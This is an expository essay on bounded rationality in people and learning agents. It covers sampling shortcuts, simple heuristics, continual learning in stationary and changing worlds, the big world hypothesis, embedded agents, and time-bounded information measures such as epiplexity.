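Suppose a driver is choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, and what he knows implies a 70 per cent chance that the bridge is the better route. If he calculated this exactly, he would always take the bridge and be right 70 per cent of the time. If he instead drew one sample from his beliefs about which route is better and followed it, he would take the bridge 70 per cent of the time and the tunnel 30 per cent, and be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If he drew three samples and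 followed the majority, he would take the bridge 78.4 per cent of the time and be right 61.4 per cent of the time. The first sample improves on a blind guess by 8 percentage points, and the next two together add only 3.4.

The table shows what the driver would earn from a long series of such choices, depending on how long it takes to act on each one. It assumes that a sample takes one unit of time, a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing.

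| Samples per choice | Right choices | Earned per 1,000 units, action takes 1 | Action takes 10 | Action takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind guess) | 50% | 500 | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 290 | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 153 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 106 | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 81 | 38.2 | 6.07 |

When an action takes no longer than a sample, the driver does best to guess without taking any samples. As Vul and colleagues also point out, one sample would halve the number of choices he could make, and even perfect accuracy could only make up for that loss. When an action takes 10 units of time, one sample is best. When it takes 100, seven are best, and nine would earn him slightly less. In that last case, exact calculation would beat seven samples only if it took less than about 15 units.

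The penalty for mistakes also affects how many samples are worth taking. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, blind guessing earns nothing on average, and the best number of samples is one when an action takes 1 unit and five when it takes 10.

These figures are for one probability and a fixed number of samples. Vul and colleagues average over all probabilities, consider choices among as many as 32 options, and find that a few samples are still enough across a wide range of assumptions about how much time or effort each sample takes. They also let the agent stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead, but this makes little difference to how many samples it should take.

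The calculation assumes that the samples come from the right distribution, so the driver must already know enough about the traffic to imagine different conditions in the right proportions. His shortcut is to draw only a few samples from this knowledge. A learner can therefore answer quickly and erratically even if it has a detailed model, so erratic answers are poor evidence that it lacks one.

Variation in people's answers is not, by itself, evidence that each person has an accurate internal model. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for, say, 45 minutes. Individual answers varied a good deal, but their spread closely matched the real distribution of baking times. Each person might have drawn one sample from an accurate internal distribution, or might have remembered only a cake or two, with different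 people remembering different cakes. Other experiments give some support to the first explanation, because repeated guesses by the same person had independent errors, as repeated samples would. Someone who knew only one case would presumably give much the same answer again.

### Simple rules that predict better

Some shortcuts replace a model. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how a baseball outfielder can catch a ball that is already high in the air. He fixes his gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This brings him to where the ball lands, even though he ignores its speed, its spin and the wind. The rule would not help someone who had to stand still and predict where the ball would land.

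More computation sometimes reduces accuracy, and a simple rule is then the better choice even for a learner with unlimited time. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore object to the idea that people settle for simple rules only because thinking takes time and effort, an explanation that depends on more computation always improving accuracy.

When data are limited, a fixed guess can be more accurate than an estimate based on the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and two learners have to estimate that figure. One ignores the tosses and always says 50 per cent, so her error is 0.1 and her squared error 0.01. The other reports the fraction of heads so far. He is right on average, but after ten tosses his expected squared error is 0.024, more than twice hers, because the fraction varies so much from one set of ten to another. His expected squared error falls below hers only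 after 24 tosses.

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the rule's average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much the rule's answers differ from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictable part of each outcome, which no rule can remove. The learner who ignores the tosses has bias but no variance, because the answer is the same for every sample. Counting the tosses removes the bias but makes the answer depend on the sample.

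If the coin instead came up heads 90 per cent of the time, always guessing 50 per cent would give a squared error of 0.16, and the learner who counts would do better from the first toss. So the simple rule works well only where most coins are nearly fair. Gigerenzer and Brighton call the study of which rules suit which environments ecological rationality. In this approach, a rule succeeds if it predicts accurately in a particular environment, and nothing is subtracted for the amount of thinking it requires. Unlike bounded optimality, ecological rationality has no formula for the best rule.

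The rule they discuss most, take-the-best, is a way to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, and ranks them by how often each has pointed to the larger city when only one of the two had the feature. The rule checks the highest-ranked cue first. If that cue tells the cities apart, it settles the answer and the rest are ignored. If not, the rule moves on to the next cue.

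Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with multiple regression and tallying on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases, while tallying gives every cue equal weight. On cases not used for fitting, take-the-best was the most accurate on average and regression the least, although regression had fitted the known cases better than tallying had. Take-the-best required looking up 2.4 cues per judgment, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Before learning the result, experienced decision theorists told Gigerenzer and his colleagues that they expected take-the-best to finish 5 to 10 percentage points behind regression.

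The figure of 2.4 covers only the cues the rule looks up in use, not the work of ranking them. That work may be modest. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) analysed simple rules of this kind on 63 natural data sets and found that a learner makes substantial progress with only a few training examples.

Take-the-best does well, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, because it ignores the relations between cues. When they changed the cue ranking to account for overlap between cues, the rule fitted known cases better but predicted new ones worse, much like the neural networks and decision trees they also discuss. A small sample contains many accidental relations, and a method that looks for relations will pick up some of them. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment with unrelated cues, where the more elaborate ranking predicted better. Take-the-best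 had no bias there and its larger error came entirely from variance, so a simple rule can have higher variance than a more elaborate one.

Extra information is not harmful in itself, and multiple regression is far from an idealised predictor. Suppose a third learner in the coin example adds twelve imaginary heads and twelve imaginary tails to the record before taking the fraction. She uses every toss, and after ten tosses her expected squared error is about 0.007, lower than that of either other learner. She does well because she started by assuming that coins are usually close to fair. Gigerenzer and Brighton could fairly reply that this assumption is also a bias, and that they argue exactly this, that every learner has to bet on some assumption.

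The two justifications for shortcuts therefore stop applying under different conditions. A learner that gives up accuracy to save time should stop doing so once computation is fast enough. A learner that uses a simple rule because it has seen only a few cases should keep the rule until it has more data, however fast its computer is. So the second justification is weaker for a language model trained on trillions of tokens than for a person who knows a dozen cities, at least on subjects that the training text covers well.

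Whether people use these rules is a separate question from whether the rules work. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that most people use them, based partly on their reanalysis of experimental data. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes this, offers its own reanalysis and calls their methods problematic.

### The cost of choosing a shortcut

Choosing a shortcut takes computation as well. Before the driver can take the best number of samples, he has to work out what that number is, which may be harder than choosing a route. He would also have to decide how long to spend working it out, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian accept that, for this reason, an agent can seldom optimise its own deliberation fully.

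Their answer is that a designer can find the best program in advance, so the agent only has to run it. Lieder and Griffiths similarly argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already given people good rules for most decisions, so nobody has to solve the formula for resource rationality in their head.

This stops the regress, but the search still takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the result. Suppose the driver habitually takes seven samples when an action takes 10 units of time. He earns 38.2 per 1,000 units, but could earn 52.7 with one sample. If he has 10,000 units left, he will gain from discovering this as long as it takes him less than about 2,750 units, assuming that he earns nothing meanwhile. If he has only 100 units left, the limit is about 27, enough time for two or three choices. If conditions change so that a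 different number of samples becomes best, he will have to search again.

Lieder and Griffiths conclude that the processes that find our heuristics are also limited, so we should not expect the heuristics to be perfect. People may even need heuristics for choosing among their heuristics. This leaves a more modest claim than the formula suggests, that people use shortcuts which a limited search found to be good enough. That is close to Simon's original claim.

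### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

Critics can also complain that too much behaviour counts as rational under the theory. In the driver's case, blind guessing is best if an action takes less than 6.25 times as long as a sample, three samples are best if it takes between about 34 and 55 times as long, and five are best from there to about 81. A psychologist who has no independent measure of how long a sample takes can always make any of these levels of accuracy optimal by assuming a suitable sampling time.

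The method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend allows this, because its last step is to revise the assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and try again if people depart from the predictions. They say that these assumptions should rest on evidence. They also allow the analysis to end with a substantial mismatch between predictions and behaviour, provided that the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to model the limits accurately.

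One way to test the theory is to predict how behaviour changes with the stakes. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 studies in which people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid off more often. People in such experiments tend to choose each option about as often as it pays, as an agent would if it based each decision on a single sample. The more people stood to gain from always choosing the better option, the closer they came to doing so, as if they were taking more samples (correlation 0.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is reasonable support, though the studies differed in other ways, and Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from the choices.

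The theory's predictions can also be wrong. In one common experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they earn more by balancing speed against accuracy. Researchers calculated when people should stop gathering evidence to earn the most per second, but Lieder and Griffiths report that people continue for longer. Because the prediction can fail, it has some empirical content. It would lose that content if someone explained the result by assuming, without other evidence, that people find mistakes unpleasant.

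Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes shift from using the theory as a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. He argues that researchers should keep the two completely separate. Lieder and Griffiths do say that the theory is a methodological device and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Even if people turned out to fall well short of the calculated optimum, the method would still be useful for measuring the shortfall.

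Researchers can decide in advance how much to penalise an artificial agent for thinking. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, using agents that learn to play Atari video games. They modified DQN, a well-known system that learns how much reward to expect from each action and, in their version, makes 12 decisions per second. The modified agent also chose how long to repeat each action, up to two-thirds of a second, and lost a fixed amount of reward for every decision. For each game, the penalty was the average reward per decision that a fully trained DQN had earned.

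The new agents scored higher than DQN in 75 per cent of 46 games and made 3.4 times fewer decisions per second. The largest gain was 487 per cent and the largest loss 30 per cent. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent tended to make more decisions just before it had to hit the ball and fewer once the ball was heading to the opponent. When Orenstein and colleagues raised the penalty for making decisions, the agents decided less often. This did little harm in Pong, but scores fell in two other games.

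The higher scores are harder to interpret than the reduction in decisions. Both kinds of agent made 40 million decisions in training, but the new ones saw more of each game because they held their actions for longer. Orenstein and colleagues note, however, that the games with the largest reductions were not reliably those with the largest gains in score. The number of decisions is also only a stand-in for the amount of computation. Each decision still runs the whole network, so the agents learned when to think but had no way to use less computation each time they did. Still, nobody chose the penalty on decisions to fit the agents' later behaviour, and the agents adjusted to it much as one would expect from the theory.

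### Rational for whom

To measure a possible nest in a crack in a rock, an ant runs around inside it for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail. It then comes back, takes a different path and responds to how often it crosses the old trail. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often in nests of half the area, so the method is accurate. But the ant has no reasons for trusting it, so one might object that "rational" is the wrong word for a shortcut that natural selection or a designer has supplied.

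Russell and Subramanian avoid the difficulty by treating utility as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't have to represent it. Lieder and Griffiths likewise present their formula as a problem for evolution and learning to solve. Both accounts can explain why an agent has a particular rule without implying that the agent has reasons for what it does.

The objection does work against inferring that an agent will use a rule sensibly because the rule was the best available. A shortcut may be the best one for the conditions in which it arose but fail easily outside them, and showing that it was the best doesn't establish that the agent can detect the difference. An outfielder who understands that his rule works only once the ball is high can do something else when it isn't, but the ant would presumably go on counting crossings if somebody had wiped away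 half the trail. Similarly, the Atari agents' designers set the charge, so if the price of electricity doubled, the agents would go on deciding at the old rate until somebody raised the charge and let them learn again.

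## Why a small agent should keep adapting, even in an unchanging world

An agent with little memory may do better by tracking, or continually adjusting to recent experience, than by converging on one fixed solution, even when the rules of its world never change. This claim is more surprising than the usual argument for tracking, which is that an agent that keeps learning after deployment can adjust to new conditions without being retrained. The usual argument is not specific to limited agents, because a predictor with unlimited resources also follows changes in the world.

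### Following a quantity that drifts

Suppose a gauge gives a noisy reading of the water level in a reservoir each day, and the level moves up or down by a random amount between readings. A learner can keep a running estimate and correct it after every reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K is the weight on new data. If the level never moved, the best estimate would be the average of all the readings, so K would be 1/n at the nth reading and would fall towards 0. If the level drifts, old readings go out of date, and the best K settles at the positive solution of

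K² / (1 − K) = variance of the daily drift / variance of the gauge's errors

When the drift variance is 1 per cent of the error variance, K is about 0.095, and a reading loses half its influence in a week. When the two variances are equal, K is 0.62, and the last two readings have 85 per cent of the total weight.

With the smaller drift, a learner that kept averaging all its readings would have an expected squared error after 1,000 days of more than three times the variance of the gauge's errors, so it would do better to use only the latest reading. With the best K, the expected squared error is less than a tenth of that variance.

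This procedure is a simple case of the Kalman filter, which is optimal when the agent's capacity is unlimited, as Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) note in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*. If the drift and the errors follow bell curves of known width, an ideal Bayesian who weighed every possible history of the water level would reach exactly the same estimate. Both learners keep changing their estimates for ever, but the rule they use to change them settles down. A changing world therefore doesn't by itself make a limited online agent behave differently from an idealised predictor.

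Wen and colleagues then let the agent retain only a limited number of bits, on average, about its past readings. Suppose the agent is tracking a single quantity that drifts but tends to return to its average. With one bit, its best estimate of the distance from the average is three quarters of the Kalman estimate, plus random noise. The limit adds a squared error equal to a quarter of the Kalman estimate's variance. With two bits, the fraction rises to fifteen sixteenths and the added error falls to one sixteenth of that variance.

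The memory limit makes the estimate cruder, but in this case old readings lose their influence at the same rate as before. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds that the best learning rate in a closely related problem does not depend on the agent's capacity. So a smaller memory is not always a reason to adapt faster. An argument for tracking based on limited memory needs a different kind of example.

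### A fixed world in which tracking wins

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, offer such an example, and Koop (2008) gives the details in her master's thesis, *Investigating Experience*. The world has twenty states, ten black ones next to one another and ten white ones. At each step the agent either moves at random to one of the two neighbouring states or stays where it is and looks at the colour. Before each look, it gives a probability of seeing black. It doesn't know which state it is in, and it has only one adjustable number, a weight w, from which it calculates

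probability of black = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each look, the agent adds the error times a fixed step size to w. The error is 1 minus the predicted probability of black if the agent saw black, and 0 minus that probability if it saw white.

Half of all looks show black in the long run, so the best fixed weight is 0, which always gives black a 50 per cent probability. This results in a log loss of 0.69 in the natural logarithms Koop uses, or 1 bit. An agent that keeps changing its weight does much better. When it looks on 80 per cent of steps, its loss is 0.10 with the best step size tested.

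Adapting helps because an agent that has just seen black is probably still in the black region. Koop calls this temporal coherence, the tendency of experience to stay similar over short periods. The 50 per cent estimate is right on average over the agent's whole life but poor almost everywhere, because most states are some distance from a border. The less often the agent looks, the further it can wander between looks and the less the last colour it saw helps. Its loss rises to 0.24 when it looks on half the steps and 0.45 when it looks on a fifth.

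Because the agent never converges here, a badly chosen step size lowers its accuracy for as long as it runs, whereas in a problem where it could converge, the main effect would be a delay. Koop also tested an agent that adjusts its own step size. When the agent looked on half of the steps, its step size ended between 4.7 and 4.9, whether it had started at 0.1 or at 10. This was within the range that gave the lowest loss in separate tests of fixed step sizes.

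### Memory in place of learning

The agent with a fixed weight is at a severe disadvantage because it has no memory. A third agent remembers the last colour it saw and predicts from that colour with a rule that never changes. If it looks on 80 per cent of steps, the best such rule gives a 98 per cent probability to seeing the same colour again. That probability falls to 94 per cent if the agent looks on 50 per cent of steps, and to 87 per cent if it looks on 20 per cent.

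| Share of steps on which the agent looks | Best fixed weight, no memory | Tracking | Fixed rule that remembers the last colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The first two columns of losses come from Koop. The last column is calculated from the rules of the world, assuming the twenty states form a ring. The fixed rule does as well as tracking in the first case and slightly better in the others, although it learns nothing while in use.

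The two methods are more alike than they seem, because the tracking agent more or less follows the rule "expect the last colour again" and uses its weight to store that colour. The best step size in the first case is 8. If w starts at 0 and the agent sees black, w jumps to 4, and the probability of black becomes 98 per cent. If the agent then sees white, w falls to about −4, and the probability of black drops to 2 per cent.

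The weight is a slightly awkward place to store the last colour seen. It slowly grows during a long run of black, so after fifty black looks in a row, the first white one lowers the probability of black only to about 13 per cent. Koop notes that very large step sizes make the agent overconfident for this reason. The weight also stays the same while the agent wanders without looking, although the last colour becomes less informative over time. Koop therefore tried shrinking the weight by a constant fraction at every step. If the agent keeps 90 per cent of its weight each time, a weight of 4 falls to about 2.4 after five steps without a look, and the probability of black falls from 98 to 91 per cent. This helped most when the agent looked on only a fifth of the steps. A fixed rule could make the same correction if it stored the number of steps since the last look.

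So the claim by Sutton and colleagues that tracking can beat any converging algorithm on a stationary problem holds for algorithms that must settle on a single weight and have no other memory. It doesn't show that an agent must keep changing its weights. An agent with fixed weights and a little memory can achieve the same result, much as a language model with fixed weights can use examples from earlier in its input.

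Tracking still has an advantage, because the tracking agent exploited the pattern without anyone having to know in advance that the last colour was worth remembering. In a world with thousands of signals, an agent with little memory can't record them all, so it has to find out which ones matter. But it could learn that once, during training, and then stop. It needs to keep learning only if the useful signals change, or if there are too many kinds of situation for one fixed choice of signals to work in all of them.

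### Learning afresh for each game of Go

The board game Go has a very large number of possible positions, even on a small board. Two players take turns placing black and white stones, and each tries to surround more territory. Each of the 25 points on a 5 × 5 board is empty, black or white, so there are about 850 billion arrangements, although the rules forbid some.

Koop compares two versions of a program by David Silver that estimates the chance of winning by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The converging version played 250,000 games against itself and kept its weights fixed after that. The tracking version started each game with small random weights. Before every move, it played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position, adjusting its weights as it went. The two versions played 200 games with each of three sets of patterns.

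| Largest pattern | Number of patterns | Tracking version wins, all games | As Black | As White | Computing time per game, tracking / converging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 82% | 43% | 3.5 / 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 90% | 71% | 5.7 / 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 93% | 80% | 9.1 / 22.2 minutes |

Black moves first and can always win on this board with perfect play, which explains the gap between the two colours. One of Koop's examples shows how tracking can help. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the converging version gives it a high weight. But in the example position, a central move loses, and Black has to play in a weaker spot near the edge to make a group of stones safe from capture. The tracking version can learn this because all its practice games start from that position.

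The advantage of tracking grew as the set of patterns grew, though it should have shrunk if tracking helps because memory is limited. Koop calls this slightly surprising and suggests that better patterns bring both versions closer to perfect play, where adjusting slightly to the current position is enough to win.

Another possible explanation is that practice games from the current position are a way of looking ahead. The converging version didn't do this and just chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimate. So the experiment varies both whether the weights change during play and whether the program spends time examining the current position. A program with fixed weights could also search ahead, and in a game this small, with enough time, it could search to the end.

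The comparison of computing times also depends on whether the converging version's training is counted once or for every game. That version trained from scratch for each game, which protected it from an unlucky starting point. If it had trained once and reused its weights, its total computing time would have been lower than the tracking version's from the third game onwards.

Silver also tested a later version of his program against the weakest level of GnuGo, an open-source program. Silver's program won 5 per cent of its games with only long-term weights from earlier self-play, 18 per cent with only short-term weights learned from the current position, and 32 per cent with both. This is better evidence for a mixture than for tracking alone. The program benefits from permanently storing what is true of Go in general and working out the rest as each position arises.

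### How large the world is

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton turned this line of thought into a general claim, the big world hypothesis, in a 2024 paper. Amii's announcement of an earlier talk, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), states the hypothesis that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which couldn't represent the best way of acting even with unlimited data. This differs from the argument that simple rules are best when data are scarce, because more data would not remove the difficulty. The talk's main conclusion was that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are a promising response.

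Whether a world counts as unchanging can depend on the agent's memory, as with the two coins that change places every 500 tosses. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) therefore defines non-stationarity relative to a particular agent. The paper calls for test environments in which the best limited agent never stops taking in information and forgetting it. It also acknowledges that in some changing environments, which it describes as unrealistic, the best policy may settle down, so the agent would no longer need to keep learning.

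Kumar and colleagues suggest judging such an agent by the average reward it earns over an endless future, given a limit on its computation. By this standard, forgetting something that will never come up again does no harm. They also conclude that the agent's regret typically doesn't shrink to zero, because the agent never has room for everything it would need to know. They say that limits on information can make it worthwhile to keep adapting forever in a stationary environment, but not that such limits always do.

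Some researchers expect large networks to capture much more of the world than the big world hypothesis allows. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which says that deep networks will continue to converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. One argument for optimism is that many networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. Such a network doesn't have to discard what it has learned about one subject to make room for another. If the regularities behind the data are simple, it may also have plenty of room for them.

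Javed replies that algorithms which work well with spare capacity can fail when the world is much larger than the agent. That is a good reason to test algorithms under both conditions, but it doesn't show which condition a given network is in. That probably depends on the task. For example, a network may have ample capacity to learn English grammar but far too little to track the current state of every business that people write about in English.

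The two hypotheses can also both be true of different things. The rules of the black-and-white world fit into a few sentences, and the rules of Go fit on a page. But the agent's position on the ring keeps changing, and nobody can store the best move for every position on a full-sized Go board. A network could therefore hold a simple, accurate model of the rules in fixed weights and still have to work out the present situation as it goes. Whether it must change its weights to do so depends on how much it can keep in memory and how much it can compute before it has to act. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the best program for a given machine may or may not be one that keeps learning.

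Javed and Sutton, who have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, take a firmer line. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that approximations have to be updated continuously. This follows if the approximation has to contain the current details of the world, but not if it only has to capture rules that stay the same.

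### An agent inside its environment

Researchers who study small agents in big worlds usually choose a limit to impose on the agent, such as a number of bits of memory. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they may reduce the benefit of making an agent larger. They instead make the agent part of its environment, so that it is smaller than the environment however large it grows.

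Lewandowski and colleagues use the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, the colours of a cell and its eight neighbours determine that cell's next colour. Given a suitable starting pattern, this rule is enough to run any computer program. An agent can therefore be a program that runs in one finite patch of the grid, receives inputs from the cells around it and changes other cells. Since the patch has finitely many cells, the agent has finitely many internal states, and they prove that any such agent has patterns of behaviour it can't produce. The proof doesn't show that the agent would ever need the missing behaviour, and a thermostat, for example, works well enough despite being much smaller than the world.

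To get from a limited agent to one that should keep learning, they have to give it a goal. The goal they propose is called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and behaviour includes the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that prints 0 forever scores almost zero, because a very short program produces its future with or without the past. So does an agent that prints fresh coin tosses, because its past doesn't help produce its future. An agent scores highly only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past behaviour.

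Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of that capacity minus a constant. A larger agent can therefore reach higher interactivity, but every agent has a limit. They also prove that if an agent pursuing interactivity stops learning, it does worse than it could have, though this result needs more careful interpretation.

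For agents in general, the proof treats learning as having stopped only if the agent's internal state never changes again. An agent could toss a coin 1,000 times, store the results and then print them over and over. Its interactivity over the next 1,000 symbols would be close to 1,000 bits, because its past contains a complete copy of its future. Its internal state changes as it keeps its place in the list, so it counts as still learning, although it will never find out anything new. The fixed rule that remembers the last colour would count as learning too. The proof therefore shows that agents in general need a memory that changes, but it doesn't show that they need to keep revising what they have learned.

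The version for trained agents does concern learning in the usual sense. Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two copies of the same predictor, one of which stays frozen while the other goes on learning:

interactivity ≈ sum of (squared error of the frozen copy − squared error of the learning copy)

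If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make identical errors and the score is zero. Even a perfect predictor would score zero, because it would have nothing left to learn. The requirement to keep learning is therefore part of the definition, as the paper more or less acknowledges when it calls the result trivial in this case. The argument about the part of the agent that chooses actions is less circular. If that part stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to learn completely, and then the score falls.

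Lewandowski and colleagues also tried to train agents to pursue this goal. Each agent used a network to choose its next action, a list of 1,000 numbers, from its previous action alone. Some networks were deep but linear. Their layers only multiply and add, so together they can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. The nonlinear network replaced negative numbers with zero between layers, which allows a network to compute far more. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, and deeper ones scored higher. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

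This suggests that a network able to represent more is not necessarily better at continuing to adapt. But Lewandowski and colleagues say that unstable training could explain some of the difference. The training method works backwards through ten future steps, so a four-layer network behaves in training like a forty-layer one. The agents also had no outside world, so the experiment doesn't test how well either kind of network would track one.

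An embedded agent has finite capacity whatever its goal, but whether it needs to keep learning depends on that goal. Suppose the same agent, in the same infinite grid, received the same reward every time it pressed a lever. Once it had learned to press the lever, it could stop learning without losing any reward. Under the standard that Kumar and colleagues propose, learning is valuable only for the reward it brings, so one has to show for each environment that an agent would get more reward by continuing to learn.

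## What counts as information for a predictor with limited computation

How much a predictor can learn from its data depends on how much computation it can do. A clear example is a pseudorandom generator, a short, fast program that stretches a few random bits, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues cite JAX, a programming library for training neural networks, which makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

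Suppose a generator turns a seed of 256 bits into a string of a million bits. A predictor with the generator's algorithm and unlimited time can try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and discard each one that gives the wrong output. After about 300 bits, only the true seed is likely to remain, and the predictor can then compute every later bit. Its total log loss is about 256 bits. A fast predictor can do no better than give each bit a probability of about 50 per cent, so its total log loss is about a million bits.

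"Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that any generator can fool every fast predictor. Whether one can depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist.

### What entropy and program length leave out

Entropy measures information for a predictor with unlimited computation. The generator has at most 2²⁵⁶ equally likely outputs, so its output has an entropy of at most 256 bits, however hard it is to predict. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, is not much larger, because the generator combined with the seed is such a program. As Finzi and colleagues point out, limiting the program's running time wouldn't change this, because the generator is fast. Recovering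 the seed from the output is slow, so a better measure has to consider predictors that start without the seed.

Xu and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020, as part of a theory of V-information. It is the lowest expected log loss achieved by any predictor in a chosen family, V, such as those that run within a given time. If V contains only fast predictors, the generator's output correctly counts as about a million bits.

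Finzi and colleagues object that the time limit in this theory applies only to using a predictor, so the best predictor in the family might be one that no feasible amount of training would produce. They also object that the loss measures only what stays unpredictable. Suppose one source is a coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time, and another alternates fair coin tosses with bits that are a complicated function of the earlier tosses. If the predictors can compute the function, the lowest loss is half a bit per symbol for both sources, even though a predictor has to learn much more for the second source than for the first.

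### Splitting data into structure and noise

To measure structure as well as noise, Finzi and colleagues use a two-part code. Imagine sending someone a program that gives probabilities for the data, followed by the data in a code based on those probabilities. The length of the message is the length of the program plus its log loss on the data, both in bits. The best program is the one that makes the expected total smallest within a time limit T:

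P* = argmin [length of P + expected log loss of P], over every program P that runs within T

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure worth learning for a predictor with this limit. The expected log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable for that predictor.

For the machine that prints 1s in pairs, tracking the machine's state saves about a quarter of a bit per symbol compared with ignoring the past. If the program that tracks the state is 100 bits longer, it makes the sum of the two terms smaller only for sequences of more than about 400 symbols. Epiplexity therefore tends to grow with the amount of data, because the savings from a longer program can add up to more than its extra length.

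The table applies the definition to three sources of million-bit strings, for a fast predictor.

| Source | Entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |
| Alternating 0s and 1s, equally likely to start with either | 1 bit | About 1 bit | Very small |
| Generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very small |

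The best program for coin tosses is short because it gives every string the same probability. The alternating pattern also takes only a short program. A fast predictor has to treat the generator's output as coin tosses, because a longer program would not lower its loss by enough to justify the extra length. Finzi and colleagues prove this for n-bit outputs that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε. Such an output has a time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε.

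The proof relies on the seed being random. If all the data came from one fixed seed, the best program would contain that seed. It would be only 256 bits longer than the generator and have no loss, although no feasible amount of training would find it. The objection to V-information partly applies to epiplexity too, because the time limit covers any work the program does to build its own contents, such as training a network, but not the search for the program.

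None of the sources in the table has much epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length. The logarithm of a million bits is only about 20, and the proof doesn't identify any such source. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

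Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and treat the training process as the program. Counting the bits in the trained weights would be misleading, because a huge network may have learned very little. A simple alternative is the area between the training loss and the final loss:

epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when the token arrives − final network's loss on that token)

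If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits, the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is zero for noise, because the loss stays flat, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls quickly.

This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and the program it implies might run too slowly. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. A student network generates candidate training examples, and a teacher network, usually trained on real data, chooses which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of choices can rebuild the trained student, so the length of the list measures how much the student learned. Each choice takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree.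 The simple estimate is typically several times larger than the strict one, but the two often rank data sets similarly.

Both estimates depend on the networks used. Finzi and colleagues tested only transformers, in a limited range of sizes and settings, so some other learner might manage with a shorter program. They don't expect this to change the order of data sets whose estimates are far apart. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks have shorter codes than smaller ones with the same loss, so two networks that predict equally well can give different estimates of how much there was to learn.

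### Working backwards from the result

In several experiments, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, and a very short program can carry out any of them. The task was to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row.

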